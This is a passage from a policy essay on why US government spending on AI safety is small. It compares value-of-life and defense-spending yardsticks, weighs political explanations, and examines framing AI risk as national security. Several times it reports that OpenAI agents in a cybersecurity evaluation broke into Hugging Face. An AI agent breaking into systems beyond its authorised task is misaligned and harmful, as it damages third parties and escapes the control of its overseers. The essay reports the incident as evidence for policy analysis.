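That weaker claim does not depend on the model. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which over 20 years is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. A program against such a risk should cost no more than that, and how much less depends on how effective the spending is. If spending a year's GDP removed only a quarter of the risk, as in Jones's main case, spending would become worthwhile only at an extinction risk of about 2.5 percent. The tournament's AI experts put the risk slightly above that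 level, and its superforecasters put it far below.

Nobody has measured how much this spending reduces the risk, and a few cheap measures might reduce it far more per dollar than Jones assumes. Counting lives in other countries would also make the main case pass easily, since the world has over 20 times as many people as the United States. Jones's results depend heavily on these inputs. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

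### A smaller program and a higher bar

Shulman and Thornley use the same VSL method but propose far less spending. The AI part of their ten-year package would cost at most $1 billion a year. On their most cautious assumptions, the whole package's benefits are about 1.6 times its cost. With their best estimate of how much the package would lower the risk, the benefits are over 5 times the cost. They are over 20 times the cost if Shulman and Thornley also use the Department of Transportation's main VSL and a 3 percent discount rate.

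A British policy adviser who had worked in government replied that a ratio of 1.6 would probably not be enough, because governments often carry out good projects badly and have other ways to spend the money. The adviser cited an average return of 8.3 to 1 for public health programs, and suggested that 3 to 1 was a reasonable bar and 5 to 1 a good case for action. Thornley answered that the estimate was meant to test how cautious the assumptions could be while still giving a ratio above 1, and that the paper should perhaps put more emphasis on its other estimates.

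The package's ratio gives little information about its AI component. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000, and would return 5 to 1 if it lowered that chance by 1 in 13,000. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century, which is about 1 percent per decade. Removing less than 1 percent of that risk would therefore be enough for the AI work to return 5 to 1.

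A program can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of money. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), uses Jones's results to argue that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024. A reader objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, or 2,000 times less than the VSL. The author replied that Jones was following US government methods, which count only American lives. That fairly describes how agencies work, but it will not satisfy someone who values all lives equally.

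### Extinction, borders and competing catastrophes

Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that the VSL shows what people would pay to prevent extinction. That use assumes that extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Many people would call it worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing. Yet the low spending per life on asteroid defense suggests that governments pay less to prevent extinction than the VSL implies. Chevalier's explanation, besides the difficulty of judging small probabilities, is that the public may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths.

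Chevalier's other objection is that one country cannot keep the benefit to itself. A government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but if it prevents an AI from causing extinction, it protects every country, including those that paid nothing. This does not lower Jones's estimate, which counts only American lives. But, as with asteroids, each government can wait for another to pay. If the United States slowed its AI development, other countries might take more risks to gain an economic advantage. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. Under their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion program that lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

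Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that very large programs cannot be judged one at a time. In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at some future date. Society would give up 40 percent of its consumption to prevent one of them, and preventing each one costs 35 percent. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve both programs. But once society has paid for the first, it would give up only 33 percent of what remains to prevent the second, so it should prevent just one.

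They then apply rough numbers to seven dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes, but not AI. Preventing any one of them on its own is worth more than it costs, but preventing all seven is not the best plan. Under one assumption about how strongly people dislike large losses, the best plan is to prevent all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If people dislike large losses more strongly, the best plan is to prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

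Pandemics and nuclear war could justify similar spending from the same income, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to spend 8 or 16 percent of GDP on AI risk. It hardly matters for Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year. Martin and Pindyck note that the usual test works well when programs are few and small compared with the economy.

### Comparing the yardsticks

Comparing AI spending with defense spending requires two probabilities, one for an AI catastrophe and one for the dangers that the military prevents, even though part of the comparison's appeal is that it seems to avoid arguments about probability. The VSL method requires only the first, and a break-even calculation can postpone estimating even that.

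Defense spending is a better yardstick for mass death in one respect, because governments build nuclear arsenals with the destruction of their countries in mind, while the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes mostly from workers who accept small extra risks for higher pay. Extending the VSL to mass death can give awkward results. Martin and Pindyck treat a disaster that kills a given share of people as equivalent to losing about five times that share of consumption, so one that killed more than a fifth of the population would count as losing more than all consumption. But governments do not value preventing mass death consistently either. The United States paid for thousands of nuclear weapons but refused to pay for fallout shelters that its own analysts expected to save tens of millions of people.

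Politics affects both numbers, but it affects the military budget more. Agencies choose which wage studies to use and can stop publishing the results, as the EPA did for fine particles, but they cannot easily change the wages workers accept. The military budget depends directly on what Congress, the armed services and contractors want. Under Lee's rule, if Congress doubled the military budget for any reason, the right AI budget would double too, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

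Neither method can give a precise figure. The table shows the annual US budget for AI safety under several of the assumptions above. It includes a narrower defense comparison based on the $95 billion a year for nuclear forces and the superforecasters' estimate of a 4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

| Method | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| Whole military, money works equally well against AI risk | $213 billion |
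| Whole military, money works 100 times less well | $2.1 billion |
| Nuclear forces only, money works equally well | $51 billion |
| Nuclear forces only, money works 100 times less well | $0.5 billion |
| VSL, Jones's low inputs, one year of spending | $340 billion |
| VSL, Jones's low inputs, ten years of spending | $34 billion |
| AI share of Shulman and Thornley's package | up to $1 billion |

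Even the smallest of these is 50 times the $10 million that the US testing center receives, and twice the $250 million that the government might spend under a generous definition of AI safety. Changing the assumptions within a method alters its estimate more than switching methods does. Most of that variation comes from assumptions about how effectively spending reduces AI risk, which neither a defense budget nor the VSL can tell us. But the VSL does limit how much a given reduction in risk is worth, so it is the better yardstick for judging a specific program. The defense comparison is more useful for asking legislators why they demand so much more proof for one program than for another.

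## Why AI safety budgets are small

The American AI testing center gets far less than any of these estimates, and the legislators closest to it wanted more funding than their own committee approved. Several theories explain why governments spend little on rare disasters. Most of them fit AI safety fairly well but don't fit government spending on missile shields, shelters or asteroid defense.

### Contractors, lobbyists and campaign money

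Defense money goes to particular companies and places, where people notice if it stops. A member of Congress whose district builds submarines can expect workers and managers to fight a cut, while each taxpayer elsewhere would save too little to care. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that governments often present rearmament as a source of growth and jobs.

Local spending also wins votes. The economists Levitt and Snyder found that about $14,000 in such spending was associated with one extra vote for a member of Congress seeking re-election, as Healy and Malhotra (2009) note in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. Divided equally among the 435 House districts, the center's $10 million would be $23,000 each, which corresponds to fewer than two votes at that rate. The 2027 request for national defense averages $3.5 billion per district, though some of that pays for forces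 abroad.

This explains large military budgets better than it explains small safety budgets. Fallout shelters would have brought construction work to nearly every district, yet Congress refused to pay for them.

AI companies have plenty of influence in Washington. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is 13 times the center's budget. Six companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July through September, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), though the company lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

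Lobbying explains the lack of rules better than it explains the lack of money. Little of the money spent on it seems to be aimed at the center's budget, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. A company has little reason to oppose a $10 million testing office, which costs it almost nothing and may reassure its customers, but binding rules could cost it far more. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and AI safety standards were among its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them meant to reduce harms, according to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

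Campaign spending could work more indirectly, by making legislators wary of the whole subject. Super PACs are groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. The two largest networks of AI super PACs are Leading the Future, whose backers include an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, and Public First, which favors more regulation. They spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Of that, $21.3 million, twice the center's annual budget, went to supporting or opposing one House candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and lost his primary in June.

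The general election gave legislators less reason to fear the industry's campaign money. Groups funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the money spent on the losing side came from cryptocurrency companies, including over $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, so the result is weak evidence about AI money. But one of the few winners they backed was a Colorado Democrat supported by the Anthropic-backed "AI safety" side of the industry. If fear of campaign money was holding safety budgets down, they should now start to rise.

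### Voters who reward relief

Healy and Malhotra offer a different explanation, based on how voters respond to spending on natural disasters. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and storm, flood and earthquake damage in more than 3,000 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. After controlling for lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings between elections, they tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there.

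Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero. The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

To find out what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra compared damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms. A 1 percent increase in that spending, about $6.7 million nationally, was followed by a 0.105 percent fall in damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so the fall was worth $49.4 million:

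$49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37 saved per dollar in one term

The savings continue in later terms but shrink because levees decay and money is worth less the later it arrives. With both included, Healy and Malhotra put the total savings at about $15 per dollar spent. The estimate is imprecise, because the margin of error on the 0.105 percent is consistent with first-term savings of anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. It is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

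They also tested why voters behave this way. Spending three years before an election had about the same effect as spending in the final year, so voters did not simply forget. Larger preparedness projects did no better with voters than small ones. The clearest difference was in who got the money, as voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. On this account, AI safety testing would win little support, because it pays voters nothing and, if it works, there is no disaster for them to see.

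A later study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), argues that voters do want prevention. It draws on a survey of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and a second survey in 2023. Asked to choose, 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most supported more prevention even if it meant higher taxes. People may claim to be more farsighted than they are, but ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

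The two studies can both be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Voters can read in a ballot measure exactly what they would be buying, while a grant for flood control may never make the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Such legislators would have little reason to publicize prevention, so voters would still not notice it. The same could easily be true of a testing center that most Americans have probably never heard of.

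The preference for relief over preparation can help explain why AI safety gets little money, but not why it gets so much less than missile defense. Nuclear weapons and missile defenses are also preparation for a disaster, and Congress funds them generously. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge a similar exception in airport security after September 11, which passengers see every time they fly.

### Leaving the bill to others

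A government may also spend little because it hopes someone else will pay, as with asteroid defense. If American research prevents a global catastrophe, about 96 percent of the people it saves live in other countries.

Asteroid defense is the best evidence against giving free riding too much weight as an explanation. It protects the whole world, yet the United States spends $300 million a year on it, 30 times the center's budget. Chevalier noted in 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained planetary defense in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. Free riding affects both programs, so it cannot explain why only AI risk spending was cut.

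It is also odd that Britain spends about 40 times as much per person as the United States, since one would expect the country with the most people at risk to pay the most, because it gains the most from its own spending. American officials may be relying on the British institute. But free riding explains why national budgets fall short of what would be best for the world, whereas Jones found, as did Shulman and Thornley, that American spending falls short even of what would be best for Americans.

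Relying on companies is closer to declared policy. ABC News reported that in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. An official who expects companies to do the testing sees a public budget for the same work as a waste.

Companies have reasons to prevent accidents, but they can lose no more than they are worth. A disaster that killed 10 million Americans would be a loss of $130 trillion, far more than the value of any company. A developer that went bankrupt would bear only a small part of that loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Carmakers also test their own cars, but the government still runs its own crash tests and publishes the results. The AI center, by contrast, stopped publishing its reports on models in 2026.

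### A small base in a small agency

Congress usually sets a program's budget by debating how much to change last year's amount, which favors programs that are already large. If Congress doubled the center's $10 million every year, it would take eight years to reach the $2.6 billion that the administration requested for nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction.

The center's place in the government makes this harder, because its money comes from a Senate bill that also funds the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and other science agencies, with $81.1 billion in total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing "competing priorities" with limited resources. NASA would get $24.9 billion and the FBI $11.5 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans,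 and the Census Bureau needs extra money to prepare for the 2030 census. The defense bill is almost 14 times as large. The Nunn-Lugar program started with $400 million from the Pentagon's existing budget, which is nearly half of what NIST, the center's parent agency, spends on its laboratory programs.

But a small base has not stopped other programs from growing quickly. Golden Dome received $24.4 billion in its first year, and the administration moved billions toward AI for science in 2026 while total research funding was due to fall. Britain's institute also belongs to a science department, yet it has eight times the center's budget. Habit therefore describes what happens to a program when nobody powerful insists on changing it, but does not explain why nobody has insisted.

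### Whether money followed the 2026 incidents

Perhaps nobody has insisted on larger AI safety budgets because no AI disaster has frightened the public as September 11 did, so officials have little blame to fear. Events in 2026 partly tested this explanation. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, insiders at AI companies warned publicly of human extinction, and voters went to the polls in November.

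By early December no new money had reached the center. The administration's request for $28 million and the House committee's approval of $20 million a year both came before the break-in. In August, members of Congress asked why the center had stopped publishing its findings. In October, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. Agencies could do all of this largely with existing staff.

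AI companies responded faster, through lobbying. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July through September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That is three times what the center receives in an average quarter.

The public was also angry about data centers, and opposition to them helped shape key races in the midterms, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Legislators can respond to that anger by blocking a data center or limiting electricity bills, but neither measure would fund testing of AI models.

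Still, less than five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, and Congress had not settled any agency's budget for 2027. Healy and Malhotra describe a slower response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. In 2006 Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control, and California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for their state's flood defenses. Experts had called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" months before the storm. The break-in was also a much smaller shock than Katrina, since it killed nobody.

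The Katrina case suggests that any increase in AI safety budgets may not last. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain such a large fall.

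Governments sometimes spend heavily on defense against a threat without a frightening event to prompt them. The United States has spent almost $500 billion on missile defense, although no enemy has ever fired a long-range missile at its mainland. People can easily picture a missile attack because they have seen missiles hit cities in other countries. An AI catastrophe is harder to picture, and experts disagree about what one would look like.

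### The case for a small public budget

Some of the gap may be reasonable, because a government can make companies pay for safety through rules, mandatory audits and liability for the harm they cause. Polluters and their customers bear most of the cost of a rule like the EPA's on fine particles. A law requiring each of ten AI developers to spend $50 million a year on independent testing would create a $500 million-a-year program without an appropriation. The companies that profit from the risk would pay to reduce it, and they know their own systems best.

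This is a good argument for a small budget in a country that has such rules. The White House's program for frontier AI is voluntary, so the federal government has a small budget without most of the rules that would justify it. Governments also need staff who understand the technology well enough to write the rules and to notice when an auditor has been too lenient with a client. Liability works for ordinary accidents, but no court could collect $130 trillion in damages after a catastrophe.

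The shortage of researchers is another reason for restraint. A sudden increase in public money might mostly raise salaries and move people from one safety team to another. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on severe AI risks, that each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, and that the field can grow by half each year without hiring people who do poor work. The field could use about $1 billion a year now and $7.6 billion in five years. All three inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the $213 billion a year implied by the comparison with the whole military would be mostly wasted, while a $100 million budget for the center would not.

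The center might struggle to use a large increase. There is a limit on how many technical experts it can hire, and it has had trouble keeping staff. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. A government that wanted the center to grow could fix much of this fairly cheaply by lifting the limit and appointing a permanent director. It could also buy computing power or pay for doctoral students, who would be ready to work in about five years. The shortage of researchers is therefore a reason to increase the budget steadily, starting soon.

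### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict a small budget, so the size of the budget is no help in choosing between them. They differ in what they predict when something changes:

| Explanation | What should raise spending | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated interests | Contracts and grants in many districts | Whether members with AI safety employers in their districts vote for more money |
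| Fear of campaign money | Defeats for industry-backed candidates | Whether members whom the super PACs opposed or threatened change their votes after 2026 |
| Voters do not notice prevention | Publicity | Whether candidates gain support in experiments that tell voters about the center's budget |
| Free riding | An agreement to share costs | Whether the United States spends less when Britain spends more |
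| Institutional habit | A move to a department with more money | Whether the center's budget grows faster after such a move |
| No felt attack | A disaster that kills people | Whether budgets jump afterward and then fade |
| Too few researchers | More trained people | Whether the center leaves money unspent and jobs unfilled |

Researchers could run the publicity experiment now, and Gilens and colleagues have already used similar methods for floods and epidemics. The other tests depend on events, several of which may happen at once. A new Congress takes office in January 2027 after an election in which AI was an issue, so a larger budget that year could result from the incidents, the voters or the weakness of the industry's campaign groups.

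The amount Congress approves for 2027 will still be informative, because the main proposals came before the break-in. An amount near $10 million would fit institutional habit. One between $20 million and $28 million would suggest that Congress was carrying out existing plans. One well above $28 million would be the first good sign that the summer's incidents had made the government willing to spend more.

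## Presenting AI risk as a national security threat

Congress might give the American AI testing center more money if lawmakers believed that AI threatened the country's survival. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures and spending become acceptable. Counterterrorism gained $75 billion a year this way after 2001. Money raised this way for AI might be spent on something other than safety.

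### What makes a threat a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in a 1998 book, *Security*. In their account, a person or group with authority, such as a minister, declares that something faces an existential threat. They call the speaker the securitizing actor and what is threatened the referent object. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or the climate. An audience, which may be the public or other officials, then has to accept the claim. If it does, it endorses "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase from the book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

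Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that a speaker who presents an issue as a security threat has made only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts the claim. Most public issues, including asteroid defense, stay in ordinary politics, where they have budgets and people argue about them openly. Terrorism became a security issue after September 11, and governments used it to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, although traffic accidents kill far more people.

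The theory is about what people accept, so it does not measure how large a threat is. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum essay, describes a hypothetical power plant whose air pollution kills ten people a year in a neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed five of its people, bombing the launch site would seem a real option. At $13 million per life, the plant does $130 million of harm a year and the missile does $65 million. If a country reacts only to the missile, its security budget is a poor guide to how much it values lives.

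Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because emergency measures escape legal and political control. Some critics answer that climate change is serious enough to need emergency measures. People who want governments to treat AI as a security threat make much the same argument.

### The case for the security framing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most ambitious version of the case in 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the AI companies might work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon.

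He expected the money to come suddenly, as it had twice before. In early 2020 officials played down Covid-19, yet within weeks Congress had provided more than 10 percent of GDP. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his nuclear research, about $135,000 in today's money, and waited months for it. The Manhattan Project later cost about $2 billion, over 300,000 times as much. The center's $10 million is therefore weak evidence of what a frightened Congress would spend. But the Covid money mostly relieved harm that people could already see, and the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, so neither is a good precedent for spending heavily to prevent a disaster.

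Aschenbrenner also thought AI companies could not keep their models from Chinese spies without vetting, monitoring and guarded buildings that only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) likewise asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. It adds that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project". Theft matters for safety as well as for military advantage, because if a company delays a model for three months to test it, a rival with a stolen copy can go ahead without testing.

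Aschenbrenner expected a government to take safety more seriously than competing start-ups do. A government with a single chain of command could use part of its lead for safety research, whereas a company that paused alone would fall behind. He admitted he was not confident that a government project would do this competently.

He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system had hacked something critical. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the White House responded with voluntary commitments and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he shares the job with the chairman of the Federal Trade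 Commission, a consumer protection agency. The group plans to consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, which looks more like ordinary politics than an emergency.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more cautious version of the case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They also treat AI as a matter of national security, and warn that capable AI hackers and virologists could help small groups cause catastrophes. But they oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because a rival would see one as a bid for permanent dominance and try to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate this idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage another's AI project before it could produce an insurmountable advantage. Each country would then hold back because it expected sabotage otherwise, a standoff they call mutual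 assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips and guard trained models, much as they do with uranium. This part of the plan is closer to Nunn-Lugar than to an arms race, and it would be useful even if deterrence failed.

Deterrence requires each country to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. A government that overestimates its rival's progress might attack a data center for no reason, and one that underestimates it would not make a threat in time. Much of the money would go to intelligence, cyber forces and chip tracking, which could slow a rival or a terrorist but would do little to show whether an American company's model was safe.

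### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States have tried a mild form of the security framing by renaming their AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and took its present name in the fall of 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| British remit | Misuse, loss of control and effects on society, including bias | Misuse, crime and loss of control, but not bias or free speech |
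| British budget | £100 million to start with, in 2023 | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year |
| American remit | Research, testing and guidelines on AI safety | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign AI models and American competitiveness |
| American budget | $10 million in 2024 | $10 million in 2026 |

The British change came days after Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. It also kept working on accidents, and launched its fund for alignment research five months later. The main work it dropped under the new remit was on bias.

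The British budget may have risen a little. If the institute and the task force before it spent the £100 million evenly over the two years to March 2025, they spent £50 million a year. The later £60 million is 20 percent more before inflation. But the government had already promised in 2023 to continue the institute's 2024/25 funding for the rest of the decade if it still needed the money, so the new name was probably not the reason it kept its budget.

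The American center got no increase, and inflation has cut the value of its $10 million by several percent since 2024. Its second renaming seems to reflect only a change in vocabulary. Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 introduced "Super Intelligence" as the government's term for AI, and other agencies changed their wording too, as Friesen (2024) notes in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA page since updated.

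According to ABC News, two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more prominence and money. Neither outcome has clearly happened. The center had already stopped publishing its reports by August, and nobody has publicly explained why, so blaming the security framing would be a guess.

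The framing may have helped the center survive, since an administration that disliked the word "safety" might have closed an office with that word in its name. The request for $28 million in 2027 also suggests that officials see some use for the center, though that sum includes work on AI dominance. In the terms of Buzan and his colleagues, both governments have adopted the language of security without taking emergency measures for AI safety.

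### How a security budget could make AI more dangerous

If Congress accepts that AI threatens the country, it will have to decide what the threat is. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official US government site, says America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. On that view, the danger is that another country wins, and the remedy is to build AI faster. *Against Aschenbrenner* finds the same priority in Aschenbrenner's essays, which mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, though word counts are a crude measure. How Congress defines the threat affects what a budget buys, because protecting America from China calls for better military AI, while protecting everyone from AI calls for testing and restraint.

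Suppose Congress added $10 billion a year for AI as a security matter, with 1 percent going to safety and the rest to military AI. The $100 million for safety would be ten times the center's present budget. If it lowered the annual chance of losing 10 million Americans by 1 in 100,000, it would be worth $1.3 billion a year. But the military spending could alarm China into skipping safety tests. If that raised the chance by the same amount, it would cancel the benefit, and a larger increase would outweigh it.

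Abiri argues that such a race is already under way. Companies and politicians in each country say that rules would let the other win, so both countries drop safeguards and neither gains a lasting lead. As evidence, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead of a few months could decide a war if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Both claims remain possible, because a small gap in today's products does not show how fast the leader could pull ahead later. Abiri also argues that good rules need not slow companies down, but much of the research on that question concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

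Secrecy is another hazard. A center that finds a way to make a model design a pathogen should not publish the method, because terrorists could use it. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Parker Jones's account of how close a hydrogen bomb came to exploding over Goldsboro became public only in 2013, more than half a century after the crash. A secret AI project could also hide its near misses, even from members of Congress deciding whether to fund more safety work.

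A focus on enemies can also draw attention away from accidents. In 2025 the American center published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation was useful, but no amount of knowledge about Chinese models would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in the following year, which an American company's agents carried out.

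### The missile gap

The United States has spent heavily before because it misjudged a threat. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. A month later the Gaither panel, which also recommended fallout shelters, warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

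In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four, and the United States had more. The 1958 forecast was at least 20 times too high, and perhaps more than 100 times.

The buildup continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although some White House advisers had thought a few hundred would be enough. McNamara reportedly believed Congress would not accept many fewer than 1,000. The armed services, their contractors and their supporters in Congress had plans that no longer depended on the original estimate.

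Some of this money was well spent. Missiles in silos and submarines were harder to destroy than bombers on runways, so a president had less reason to launch them on the first warning of an attack. But Congress refused most of the money for fallout shelters. The American lead may also have made war more likely, since it was probably one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for putting Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

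A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct, because satellites can photograph a launch pad but not a better training method. It could also be more dangerous. The false belief in a missile gap mostly wasted money, but a country that planned to sabotage any rival close to superintelligence might attack because it overestimated a rival's progress.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

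Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is already weakening safety standards. Engineers usually begin with a risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone has to act. Khlaaf and West want elected representatives, regulators and the public to help set it, because deciding how many deaths are acceptable is a political question. Without such a threshold, they argue, AI companies choose their own and use the fear of losing to China to justify deploying systems that would fail an ordinary safety review.

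Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life, and a design target of one per 100 million. In today's United States, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target about three. Starr did this work during a nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and West see no reason a race with China should require lower standards.

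They say the language of safety has changed too. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies apply the term to broad claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying how small the chance of one must be. One common industrial standard, by contrast, sets four levels of reliability. A safety system may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and up to 0.01 percent at the highest. An engineer has to know which level is required before deciding whether a test result is good enough.

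Khlaaf and West also object to general tests of AI models that are not tied to a specific job. Aviation regulators do not certify a generic vehicle, and a high score on puzzles does not show that a model can pick out a military target. A Pentagon task force meant to work out how to evaluate such models ended instead with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Company secrets and military classification make test results hard for outsiders to check. Khlaaf and West argue that safety engineering makes power plants reliable, in reply to Vance's claim that the AI future would be won by building things like "reliable power plants" rather than by "hand-wringing about safety".

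This argument is strong for military uses of AI, where it is possible to define a clear task and a required failure rate. It is weaker against the testing that the British and American institutes do. Khlaaf and West consider fears about what general models might do on their own speculative, but that view is harder to hold since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A safety case for one approved use would not have covered the break-in, because nobody had approved it.

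We can also apply Starr's thresholds to the estimates that Khlaaf and West distrust. The superforecasters put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13 percent, which implies an average annual risk of death of at least 1 in 37,000 per person. That is within Starr's upper limit but about 2,700 times his design target. The AI experts' estimate of 12 percent implies a risk of at least 1 in 6,500, which is above the upper limit. Even the superforecasters' lower estimate would call for much safer systems by the standard of nuclear power.

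### Cooperation between rivals

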